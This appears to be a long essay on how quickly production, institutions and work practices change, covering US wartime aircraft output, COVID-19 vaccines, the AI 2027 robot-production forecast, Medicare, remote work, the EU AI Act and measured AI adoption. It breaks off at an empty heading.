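Few people accurately predicted how many planes the United States would build during the war. In May 1940, President Roosevelt called for 50,000 a year, a goal that no responsible officer in the War Department had suggested, according to the official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*. The industry could build 15,000 a year that summer. Henry Ford was too optimistic, announcing that he could build 1,000 planes a day when the whole country never built many more than 300.

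### How much the programme owed to earlier work

When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, none of the combat-aircraft plants that the US government had authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane. Production through 1942 relied on older plants that their owners had already enlarged. Britain and France had paid for much of that enlargement. Their orders roughly quadrupled American capacity for aircraft engines, and *The Army Air Forces in World War II* estimates that these orders brought forward the peak of production by as much as a year. The industry also had spare capacity, since most aircraft plants in 1938 were running little more than one shift a day.

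Engineers had started work on eleven of the twelve main Army combat aircraft before 1941, including the B-17 bomber, which they began in 1934. The six planes begun between 1936 and 1938 took an average of four and a quarter years to go from the first design work to the 500th aircraft. The five begun between 1939 and January 1941 took about three years. The B-17 took almost eight, mainly because the Army ordered so few before the war.

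The emergency cut design and early production time by less than 30%, while output rose 45-fold. Some of the later planes were much more complicated, so the engineers probably sped up more than these averages show. Even so, the quickest of the twelve, the P-51 fighter, took two years. A crash programme that needs a new design may spend most of a four-year period preparing to mass-produce it.

### Car factories and Willow Run

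New plants were slow to reach full production, even though the army put construction on a 24-hour schedule after Pearl Harbor.

| Job | Average time to full production |
| --- | --- |
| New aircraft assembly plant | 31 months, including 18 to the first acceptable plane |
| Switching an aircraft plant to another type of plane | 28 months |
| New engine plant | 23 months |
| Converting a car-engine factory to aircraft engines | About 23 months |
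| Enlarging a plant already in production | 21 months |

Converting a car-engine factory took as long as building a new engine plant, because making the special machinery took as long as constructing the building. Conversion was quicker for most other products.

The car companies resisted conversion at first. They had their best sales since 1929, and they said only 10 or 15% of their machine tools could make munitions. The government stopped production of passenger cars after 31 January 1942, and by June the industry was using about 66% of its tools for war work. Car companies eventually built well over half of the country's aircraft engines, but many of those engines came from new factories. Time magazine reported that Ford broke ground on its engine plant before it had a contract, and that production was still not expected before the following August.

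Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, in Michigan, was also a new building. William Knudsen, who led the government's production effort, asked car companies for help with bombers in October 1940. Ford planned a full car-style assembly line from the start but struggled to adapt the B-24 to it. It delivered its first complete B-24 in September 1942, and a year later army officials seriously suggested that the government take over the plant. Output peaked at 428 bombers in August 1944, almost four years after Knudsen's request and five months after national production had peaked. Willow Run produced more airframe weight that year than any other plant in the country, so an assessment in 1943 would have badly underrated it.

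Haste also caused problems that don't appear in the output totals. The White House wanted as many complete planes as possible, so the air corps neglected spare parts. By the summer of 1941 it was using about a fifth of its new planes for parts. Factories couldn't keep stopping their assembly lines to change a design, so special centres altered planes after they left the factory. These centres employed more than 45,000 people at their peak. By the end of 1943 the country clearly had more munitions plants than it needed.

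The price of each plane nevertheless fell. A B-17 cost $301,000 before 1942 and $188,000 in 1945, because the savings from volume and experience exceeded the added cost of rushing production. These prices somewhat understate the programme's cost, since the government had separately paid for 89% of the $3.8 billion invested in aircraft plants.

### COVID-19 vaccines

Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January 2020. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on 2 December, less than eleven months later. Before then, the usual example of fast vaccine development was the mumps vaccine, which took about four years in the 1960s.

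Vaccine developers normally finish one stage before they pay for the next, because most candidates fail. In 2020 they overlapped the stages. Moderna began testing its vaccine on people in March, while animal studies were still under way. Pfizer and BioNTech combined the second and third phases of their trial, regulators reviewed data as it arrived, and companies manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Developers saved time mostly by not waiting between stages.

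Manufacturing vaccines before trial results were known meant risking money on doses that might have to be thrown away. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme, committed roughly $18 billion by the end of 2020, spread over several candidates. It paid for Moderna's late-stage trials and early production. Pfizer took no American development money and carried that risk itself, but the US government had agreed to buy 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine was authorised.

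Some steps in testing Covid-19 vaccines had a minimum duration. People received Pfizer's two doses three weeks apart, and the American regulator wanted a median of two months of safety data after the second dose. Researchers also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. The final analysis used 170 cases among more than 40,000 people, and those cases accumulated in only a few months because the virus was spreading fast. The same trial could have taken years for a rare disease.

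The research behind the vaccines was much older, and development took thirty years if counted from early experiments in mice. By 1990 scientists had injected mice with messenger RNA, the molecule these vaccines use, and found that the animals' cells made proteins from it. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to modify the molecule to cause less inflammation. In 2018 regulators approved the first RNA drug delivered in fatty particles. Researchers working on MERS, a related coronavirus, had also learned how to stabilise the protein that the vaccines would target.

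Distribution of Covid-19 vaccines started slowly. The United States aimed to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020 but reached fewer than 3 million. About half of Americans had received a dose by the end of May 2021, and about half of the world's population had by that November. Only about a tenth of people in low-income countries had received one at the start of 2022. The overall rollout was still very fast by historical standards, partly because clinics already knew how to give injections.

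| | American aircraft | COVID-19 vaccines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people compressed | Growth of output, reassignment of car-industry tools | Waits between trial stages, regulatory review, start of manufacturing |
| What they compressed little or not at all | Design of new planes, time to bring a new plant to full output | Basic research, gap between doses, safety follow-up, supply to poor countries |
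| Cost | $45 billion, no new passenger cars from early 1942, surplus plants, shortage of spare parts | About $18 billion in the United States by the end of 2020, including money for candidates that failed |

American funding for the vaccine programme was less than 0.1% of a year's national output, so speeding up a change doesn't always require a war economy. The aircraft programme had to build an industry, while the vaccine programme mostly had to test and manufacture a small product.

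### Why these programmes could move fast

Each programme had one widely accepted goal, which officials could measure in planes or doses. Governments guaranteed a buyer and relaxed rules that would normally have slowed the work, and the people doing it already knew most of what they needed. France's nuclear programme had most of the same advantages.

For much of the summer of 1940, the United States had a goal and capable manufacturers but bought almost no planes, because the guarantees were not yet in place. Roosevelt had set the goal in May, but in June Congress cut the permitted profit on aircraft contracts from 12% to 8% of cost, and manufacturers refused to sign. Seven weeks after Congress voted money for 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for 33. The companies also feared that a short emergency would leave them with useless factories, so they wanted to write off the cost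 against tax over five years instead of the sixteen to twenty required by existing law. In October, Congress replaced the profit limit with a tax on excess profits and allowed the five-year write-off.

The car companies faced a different problem. None would convert its factories and lose customers unless all its competitors did the same. Higher munitions prices might eventually have persuaded them, but the order to stop making cars applied to every company and so solved the problem at once.

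These examples are famous because they succeeded, and people who argue that rapid change is possible seldom cite crash programmes that failed. The US government spent more than $23 million on a New Orleans plant for Higgins Aircraft to build C-46 transport planes. Higgins had a guaranteed buyer and a design that another company was already producing, but it completed only two planes before the war ended. Some Covid-19 vaccines also failed. Merck abandoned both of its candidates in January 2021, and CureVac's first vaccine was only about 48% effective.

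Neither programme depended on any one of these projects, because governments had backed several suppliers at once. A programme's success is therefore poor evidence of how likely a single rushed project is to work. Estimating that likelihood would require a list of rushed projects drawn up before anyone knew the results.

### Forecasts of rapid robot production

AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, explicitly uses wartime conversion as a model. In one of its two endings, superintelligent AI systems direct people to convert existing factories to robot production during 2028, in special zones where governments have waived most rules. By the end of that year, the factories make a million robots a month. If the zones were cut off from the rest of the economy, their output would double in about a year.

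AI 2027 guesses in its notes that the conversion would go about five times as fast as in the Second World War, and describes the guess as reasonable but very uncertain. Nearly all of the scenario's schedule depends on that guess. CSIS's *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* reports that China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than all other countries combined. Installations worldwide that year were therefore below 590,000, and a million a month would be at least twenty times that rate. At the rate American aircraft numbers grew from 1939 to 1944, a twentyfold increase would take about four years. At five times that speed, it would take between nine and ten months.

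Better management could plausibly save a lot of that time. According to a study quoted in the official history, the slow growth of management teams was one of the main limits on wartime expansion. In March 1943, Charles E. Wilson, who chaired the Aircraft Production Board, blamed production delays on poor management, while the Army Air Forces blamed shortages of materials. Aluminium supplies improved soon after the government began allocating metals more carefully, which suggests Wilson was at least partly right. But new aluminium plants and better ways of shaping the metal also helped, and machine tools had been scarce for more than two years. An AI system could plan around such shortages without being able to end them quickly.

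The quantity of material is less of a problem. If each robot weighed 100 kilograms, twelve million a year would weigh 1.2 million tonnes. AI 2027 estimates that Tesla's Shanghai factory alone makes about 1.5 million tons of cars a year. Specialised parts such as motors, gears and sensors are more likely than steel to delay production.

The war offers little evidence that a whole economy can double every year, which is a much stronger claim than rapid growth in one product. Aircraft makers could multiply their output because they started at 0.5% of the economy and took workers and metal from the rest of it. According to official figures, the American economy grew by about three-quarters in real terms between 1940 and 1944, a rate that would double it in roughly five years. Even that growth relied on people who had been unemployed or outside the workforce. Kokotajlo and colleagues recognise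 the difference, and expect the human economy to help the robot economy most while the robot economy is still small.

One argument for the one-year figure is that a car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. But a car factory doesn't make its own machinery, and it depends on steelworks, mines, power stations and hundreds of suppliers, all of which would have to double as well.

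Later work addresses this objection more directly. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought, argues that robots building robots could double in number about once a year at first, and faster later. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also estimates roughly annual doubling for a fully automated economy. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, so his estimate includes suppliers. In an interview with Forethought, he says that he treats labour as free and that the result holds under conservative assumptions and heavy regulation. Free labour matters because extra machines are of little use today without extra people to run them.

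Construction time could still slow this growth considerably. Suppose that factories reproduce fast enough to double every year if new ones start work immediately, but that each new factory actually takes L years to start. The yearly growth rate r then satisfies

r = 0.69 × e^(−rL)

A 31-month delay, the time a wartime assembly plant needed, raises the economy's doubling time from one year to 2.2 years. If AI cuts the delay to a fifth, the doubling time is 1.3 years. Over four years, the economy would grow 16-fold with no delay, about 8-fold with the shorter delay and 3.5-fold with the wartime delay.

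The robots may also not be ready. The wartime programme mass-produced planes that engineers had largely designed already, whereas most industrial robots, according to CSIS, do a few repetitive tasks in predictable surroundings. General Motors tried to build a factory without human workers in the 1980s, but its robots couldn't tell car models apart or paint properly, and the company eventually closed it, according to The Economist's *Manufacturing's 'ChatGPT moment' has arrived*. This failure is weak evidence against *AI 2027*, which assumes AI systems that could easily have told the cars apart. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, has called Elon Musk's plans for household robots "pure fantasy thinking", Fortune (2026) reports. But Brooks expects successful robots to have wheels and not look human, and factories could use such robots.

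Forecasters differ widely on how quickly humanoid robots will spread. Bank of America projects 3 billion of them by 2060, according to Fortune. If factories made 12 million in 2029 and doubled production every year, their cumulative output would pass 3 billion in 2036.

AI 2027 also assumes most of the political conditions that made wartime production possible. In its scenario, governments are in an arms race, suspend ordinary rules and attract trillions of dollars of investment. Very capable AI might arrive without any of these conditions. Manufacturers could then be in much the same position as the car companies of 1940, which could have converted their factories but earned more by leaving them as they were.

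## How long laws, rules and working practices take to change

Wartime aircraft makers and vaccine developers moved fast partly because governments relaxed the rules that normally slowed them. In *The New Institutional Economics* (2000), the American economist Oliver Williamson gave a rough idea of how long such rules usually last. He divided institutions (the customs, laws and organisations that shape what people do) into four levels. Each level limits the one below it, and the higher levels change more slowly.

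| Level | Examples | Williamson's time scale | Chance of a major change in 4 years | In 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customs | Religion, social norms | Centuries or millennia | 1% | 6% |
| Formal rules | Constitutions, laws, property rights | Decades or centuries | 12% | 49% |
| Governance | Contracts, the organisation of firms | One to ten years | 55% | 98% |
| Prices and output | Wages, quantities sold | Continuous | Certain | Certain |

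The last two columns are an illustration and not part of Williamson's scheme. They are based on the assumption that major changes arrive at random, on average once every 300 years for customs, 30 for formal rules and 5 for governance. If the average gap is N years, the chance of at least one change within T years is 1 − e^(−T/N). On these assumptions, forecasters can usually treat the main formal rules as fixed over four years, but not over twenty.

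Williamson states his time scales without measuring them. They also mostly describe how often institutions change, rather than how long a change takes once it has begun. He makes an exception for wars, coups and financial crises, which occasionally allow broad reform, though he thinks the attempts often fail.

Gérard Roland, in *Fast-Moving and Slow-Moving Institutions* (2004), explains that customs change slowly because nobody has the authority to change them. Political institutions can change almost overnight. Legal systems fall in between, because a parliament can rewrite a law in a day but enforcement depends on people accepting it. Roland compares the process to an earthquake, in which pressure builds slowly along a fault and then suddenly reshapes the land. If he is right, a sudden reform may depend a lot on decades of earlier change, and counting only from the reform makes the change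 look faster than it was.

### Medicare in eleven months

Congress created Medicare, the public health insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over, in July 1965, and it took effect on 1 July 1966. By then, 18.9 million people were entitled to hospital cover, and 92% of those eligible for the optional cover for doctors' bills had signed up, according to the Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968*.

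The government could enrol people this quickly because it already had about four-fifths of them on its pension rolls. It posted them application cards with their names and numbers already punched in. Existing insurers handled the claims and took longer to learn the work. Hess reports in *Medicare's Early Months* (1967) that they sent back 30 to 40% of patients' claims for more information at first, but fewer than 5% by the spring of 1967.

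The political dispute over Medicare took much longer than the administrative work. President Truman asked Congress for national health insurance in 1945, twenty years before Medicare passed.

Medicare also enforced a rule that hospitals had largely ignored. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited federal funding of racial segregation, but many hospitals stayed segregated, and efforts at voluntary change had failed by mid-1965, according to The Common Reader's *Of Medicine and Desegregation*. *Hospital Title VI Enforcement During the implementation of Medicare* (Smith, 2023) reports that in March 1966 the federal office responsible had five staff, no travel budget and almost 8,000 facilities to certify by July. In April, fewer than half of the country's hospitals complied, and only 25% of those in the South, according to a conference summary from the American Public Health Association.

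The government then recruited hundreds of volunteers from its own agencies to inspect hospitals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that nearly all hospitals ended formal segregation within three months. After the first ten months of Medicare, Hess counted only about 55 hospitals that met the medical standards but lacked civil rights clearance, plus perhaps 100 that hadn't applied.

Money probably made most of the difference. The Surgeon General expected most hospitals to get more than 30% of their income from Medicare, according to the newspaper AFRO, and a segregated hospital would get no Medicare money.

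Some hospitals only pretended to comply. During an inspection, one dressed a white administrator in a patient's gown and put him in a room with a Black patient. In Mississippi, where resistance was strongest, only 34% of hospital beds were in compliance when Medicare began. The high national compliance rate also refers only to formal segregation, so it is weak evidence about how fairly staff treated patients afterwards.

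### Working from home

Americans worked 0.4% of paid days at home in 1965 and 7.2% in 2019, according to *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023). The share jumped to 61.5% in 2020 and fell to 28% by June 2023. It was about 26% in July 2026, according to *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). About a third of the pandemic jump has therefore lasted six years.

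The 2019 figure comes from time diaries and the recent ones from an online survey, which may include too many people comfortable with technology. But Buckman, Barrero and colleagues (2025) found in *Measuring Work from Home* that different surveys agree much better once they use the same definitions, and their preferred estimate was also about a quarter of paid days. Home working may still be shrinking slowly. Among people with a four-year degree, the share of days worked from home fell from 34.8% in 2023 to 30.8% in the first months of 2026.

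The survey's researchers describe the lasting increase as equal to almost 40 years of pre-pandemic growth, but that number depends heavily on how the old trend is extended. The same increase would have taken about 150 years if the share had kept rising by as many percentage points a year as it did between 1965 and 2019, or about 24 years if it had kept growing by the same percentage a year.

The technology for remote work was ready before 2020. Zoom, Slack, Dropbox and home broadband did not exist in 2000, but by 2018 more than 70% of American adults had broadband at home. So the pandemic changed how people used equipment that many of them already had.

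Barrero and colleagues think the shift to home working hadn't happened earlier because employers and workers didn't know how well it would work. A single firm couldn't easily find out while its customers and suppliers still expected to meet in person. In 2020 firms had to try it at the same time, and most American workers said they got more done at home than they had expected. Workers who enjoy being at home may overrate their productivity, but other evidence also supports the explanation. Countries with longer and stricter lockdowns had more home working afterwards.

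The type of job limits how much people can work from home, and managers decide how close to that limit a firm gets. Over the past year, 62% of full-time employees worked entirely on site, 26% split the week and 12% worked entirely at home. Policies differed even between carmakers hiring engineers. In 2022, 45% of Honda's American advertisements for these jobs allowed some remote work, compared with 8% of Ford's and none of Tesla's. The boss's age seems to matter less, so waiting for a new generation of managers would probably have changed little. *Younger Firms and CEOs Allow More Work from Home* (Aksoy, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) found an average of 1.4 days a week at home under chief executives younger than 30 and 1.1 under those aged 60 or older.

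### The seventeen years of medical research

People often say that research takes 17 years to reach medical practice. The figure comes from *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement* (Balas and Boren, 2000). *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found that Balas and Boren had added up delays from separate studies of different stages. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years, and including the full range makes the total 17 to 23 years.

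Two later estimates also came to 17 years, which makes the number look better supported than it is. One traced five advances in research on newborn babies back through four generations of citations. This span was 13 years for a substance that helps premature babies breathe, 21 for intravenous feeding and 17 for the other three. It ended at a research paper, before any treatment on a ward. The other estimate measured the time from a drug's discovery to its sale, and Morris and colleagues' summary gives 17 years as the top of the range and 12 as the middle value. *How long does biomedical research take?* also points out that the three estimates cover different, overlapping parts of the process.

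Forecasting how fast doctors will adopt AI requires knowing how much time passes between convincing evidence and routine use, which these studies barely measure. Research on heart disease took roughly 9 to 14 years to reach British guidelines, and research on mental health took 6 to 11. But doctors don't have to follow guidelines, and they don't always wait for evidence. American doctors widely gave heart attack patients preventive lidocaine, a drug that steadies the heartbeat, for 25 years without evidence that it worked.

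*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines how a crisis could cut the 17 years to 17 months. The comparison is unfair to ordinary medicine because the 17 months exclude the decades of earlier research behind the vaccines.

### Permission for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a good test of regulatory delay because in many places a company needs permission before it can carry passengers. In 2009 Google began the project that became Waymo. California passed its first law on self-driving cars in 2012, and its rules allowed tests with a safety driver from 2014 and without one from 2018. In August 2023, eleven years after the first law, the state let Waymo and its rival Cruise charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

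Arizona required much less than California, and Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020. The cars therefore weren't ready for most of the fourteen years between the start of the project and the San Francisco decision. California's slower approval explains at most about three of those years, and probably less, since San Francisco's streets are harder to drive.

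Regulators can withdraw permission much faster than they grant it. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had hit. California suspended Cruise's permits about three weeks later. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

Even with permission to operate, Waymo had to add cars, depots and cities. Waymo reported that its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 250,000 a week in April 2025. That was very fast growth, but Uber was then providing more than 200 million trips a week worldwide.

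### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act is a current example of how long a large new law takes. Apart from a few outright bans, its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which must have risk controls, records and human oversight.

| Date | Step | Time since the proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2021 | European Commission proposes the law | |
| August 2024 | Law enters into force | 3 years 3 months |
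| February 2025 | Bans on a few uses begin | 3 years 9 months |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for makers of general-purpose models | 4 years 3 months |
| August 2026 | Original date for most high-risk duties | 5 years 3 months |
| December 2027 | New date for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 6 years 7 months |
| August 2028 | New date for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 7 years 3 months |

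ChatGPT appeared nineteen months after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, while legislators were still writing the law, and they then added duties for general-purpose models. Passing the law took up much of the time that a four-year forecast covers.

The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, partly because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were late. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before most high-risk duties were due to begin. It took eight months, compared with 39 for the original law, because it was a much smaller change and the approaching deadline gave lawmakers a reason to finish.

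Three years is quick compared with the decades or centuries Williamson gives for formal rules to change. But he was describing major changes to a whole system of rules, and changing a single law is a smaller step, as Roland's distinction between laws and legal systems suggests.

### What shortens the delay

A crisis speeds up change most when people are waiting for each other to act. In 2020, offices already had the tools for remote work and lacked only a reason to try them at the same time. A crisis helps less when change depends on something that takes time to produce, such as a trained workforce or the results of a long trial.

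A mandate can solve the same waiting problem if someone enforces it. A Southern hospital that integrated alone in 1965 might have feared losing white patients to a segregated rival. That fear weakened when every hospital faced the same deadline and the same loss of income for missing it. The 1942 ban on making cars worked similarly. Title VI became law in 1964, but it did little for hospitals until the government backed it with funding conditions and inspections.

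Competition between governments can also speed up approval. Roland notes that American states can experiment with new rules and copy the ones that work, while centralised systems tend to change rarely and abruptly. In December 2016, after California revoked the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars, the company moved them to Arizona, whose governor welcomed them. Arizona's lighter rules let companies start sooner but gave people on the road less protection. In March 2018, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian there, and the state suspended Uber's tests.

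New rules tend not to change practice when compliance is burdensome and nobody checks. Many employers now require staff to come to the office, but 70% of American firms don't monitor whether they do (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2025, *Tapping Business and Household Surveys to Sharpen Our View*). A forecaster who counted the written policies would probably overestimate the return to the office.

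### Which uses of AI need new rules first

Existing law already allows most of what people want to do when they use AI to draft letters, write code or search their firm's own files. Workers need at most their employer's consent, and delays in passing new laws don't hold them back. The postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties gives companies sixteen more months to use hiring software without meeting those duties, though data protection and discrimination law still apply.

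Handing a whole job to an AI system usually requires changes at Williamson's third level. A company has to decide who checks the work, who pays for mistakes and what its contracts with customers allow. Companies can do this within a few years if they want to, and a crisis or a successful rival could make them move faster.

Other uses need permission from outside the firm. A driverless taxi needs a permit in many places, and an AI system that prescribes medicine without a doctor would generally need a change in licensing law and an insurer willing to pay for it. This is partly why people expect safety-critical fields to adopt AI slowly. Within four years, such uses may spread mainly where they are already approved, but over twenty years other places would have time to approve them too.

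Many professions have an intermediate option: AI does the work and a licensed person signs it off. This needs little or no new law, but it limits the gain. If a doctor used to spend ten minutes on a case and now spends two checking the AI's answer, each doctor can handle at most five times as many cases, however fast the AI becomes. To handle more, the clinic would have to check less carefully or get the law changed.

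## AI adoption since 2022 and its measured economic effects

Drafting letters, writing code and searching a firm's files need no new law, so they are a good test of how fast people adopt AI when rules aren't in the way. For these uses to affect national statistics, people have to get access to AI, start using it, use it often and finish tasks faster, and their firms have to turn the saved time into more output. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Americans have taken the early steps very quickly, but the measured effects get smaller at almost every later step.

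### Who uses AI at work

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that 45% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) in late 2024. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) put the share at 54.6%. VentureBeat's *Generative AI adoption surpasses early PC and internet usage, study finds* gives a lower figure of 39.4% after two years, but this is still nearly twice the 20% that it says personal computers reached in three. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the internet took about five years to reach the level of adoption that AI reached in two.

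The economists attribute this lead to faster adoption at home. As in Epoch AI's comparison with household goods, AI had an advantage because it ran on devices people already owned. Its lead at work, which matters more for productivity, is probably smaller.

Figures for use at work vary by a factor of almost eight, even within the United States in the second half of 2025.

| Measure | Share | Who answered |
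| --- | --- | --- |
| Labour force at firms that have adopted any AI | 78% | Senior managers |
| Labour force at firms using language models | 54% | Senior managers |
| People using generative AI for work | 41% | Individuals |
| Firms using AI in any function, weighted by employment | 32% | Firms |
| Firms using AI in any function | 18% | Firms |
| People using generative AI every day at work | 12.6% | Individuals |
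| Firms using AI to produce goods or services | 10% | Firms |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) gives the three highest figures. The 18% and 32% figures come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney and colleagues, 2026), which used a supplement to the Census Bureau's business survey.

The 18% figure gives every firm equal weight, whether it has five employees or five thousand. Weighting firms by employment raises it to 32%, which closes more than half of the gap with what individuals report. Some of the remaining gap may come from people who use AI without their employer's involvement. Humlum and Vestergaard (*Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, 2026) surveyed Danish workers in eleven occupations well suited to chatbots. Among those whose employers neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided tools or training, about 40% had used a chatbot at work.

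The gap between 10% and 18% is mostly due to wording. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November it began asking about "any of its business functions", and the measured share rose immediately from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026). Under the old question, firms using AI only for marketing or accounts could answer no. The new question accounts for about seven of the thirteen percentage points by which measured use rose, from about 7% in early 2025 to at most 20% in May 2026, so joining the two series to show that use nearly tripled overstates the growth.

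The St. Louis Fed's economists seem to go too far in concluding that the gap between worker and firm surveys was mostly illusory. Based on how answers to narrow and broad questions compared in Europe, they had predicted that 34% of American firms would report using AI for any purpose, twice the share found with the new question. They suggest that the European survey records more use because it lists eight specific technologies.

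Allen reports that the share of firms using AI grew by 68% in the year to September 2025 under the old survey question. Under the new question, the share stayed between 17% and 20% from December 2025 to May 2026, according to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Growth came from firms with at least 20 employees, and 37% of firms with 250 or more employees said they used AI.

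Firms have predicted their own adoption fairly well so far. At the start of 2025, about 9% planned to be using AI within six months, and adoption in June was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026). Around the end of the year, firms expected the share to reach 22% within six months, slightly above the range the Census Bureau had recorded by May. The samples are large, but only about 10% of firms answered the supplement, according to a description of the survey published by the National Academies. If firms that use AI are more willing to answer questions about it, the true share is lower than the measured one.

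### How much people use it

The share of working-age adults who use AI daily at work rose only from 12.1% in August 2024 to 12.6% in August 2025, according to a survey by Bick and colleagues reported in Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*. Overall use rose by ten percentage points over about the same period, so most new users used AI at home or only occasionally at work.

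Other surveys differ on whether AI use at work is rising. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* reports that Jon Hartley of Stanford University and colleagues found a fall from 46% in June 2025 to 37% in September, while surveys by Gallup and by Bick and colleagues showed continued growth. A real fall of nine points in three months seems unlikely without some event to cause it. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses data from Bick and colleagues, reports that workers are using AI more often and saving more time.

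Within firms, use is often narrow. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms with AI use it in three or fewer business functions. In August 2026 Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 people who had taken its course for small-business owners. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% used AI, but only 18% of those users had fully integrated it into their core operations. Owners who take business courses are probably more eager than most to try new tools, so the 86% is weak evidence about small firms in general.

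A rough calculation shows why it matters how often workers use AI. Suppose 12.6% of workers use it every day and each saves one hour in eight. That frees 1.6% of all working time. If they spend that time on equally valuable work, output per hour paid rises by 1.6%, or about half a percentage point a year over three years. This is half the threshold for broad economic effects. Occasional users would add something, but an hour a day is a generous assumption. In Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, paid for the chatbots and trained people to use them, 28% of workers used them daily and 19% said they saved more than an hour a day. Most workplaces offer less support.

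### From faster coding to released software

Programming offers the best evidence on whether faster tasks lead to more output, because software companies record each step. In controlled experiments, AI has made programmers 21 to 56% faster on isolated tasks. But in the largest field study of experienced open-source developers, AI made them 19% slower. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites both results and examines what happened when a whole company tried to double its output.

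In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before merging it. He and colleagues analyzed records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers wrote an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 2.09 times as many, 44.3, in April 2026.

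To separate AI's effect from other changes at the company, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after first using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate is a 1.46-fold increase in output. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came with continued use. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, give average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows over time. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, so the exact effect is uncertain.

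The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The gain was much larger in code repositories created since 2022 (44%) than in older ones (12%, which could be chance). Newer repositories also use more modern technology, so the age of the code may not be the cause.

Reviewing became the bottleneck, as the company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests in total but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Humans reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, while automated tools reviewed 84%, up from about 19%. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but approved roughly twice as many pull requests without comment as before. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so there was no sudden drop in quality, though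 this measure would miss slower damage such as code that is hard to maintain.

The company's monthly spending per developer on Claude Code, its main AI tool, rose from $42 to $856 between July 2025 and April 2026, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. Intensity of use therefore grew much faster than output. Intensity can also grow without any new users, and surveys that measure only how often people use AI would not capture that growth.

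This company didn't limit how much AI its engineers could use, and its managers wanted the technology to succeed, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound. Even there, doubling the count took ten months, and the count doesn't measure what the changes were worth to customers.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured more of the process, using data on over 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub. It covers three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that edit code alongside a developer, and agents that work alone until a task is done. Many developers who seem not to use AI use it privately, so the economists matched each adopter with a similar developer from one year earlier. The table shows the combined effect of all three generations.

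| Stage | Output relative to no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. With equal weights, chosen only for illustration, the output of a stage is

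output = (0.5 × A⁻³ + 0.5 × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where A is the work arriving from the previous stage, H is human effort, and both start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of A raises it by only 26%, because people still have to do their part. AI could remove this limit by taking over the human part as well, as automated review had begun to do at the company He and colleagues studied.

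Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen on most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues tracked, including Apple's and Google's, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not risen on any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data leave out software that companies write for themselves, where AI could be saving money.

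The average effect across all programmers may be smaller still. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and that this has raised online code contributions by 3.6%.

### What firms report

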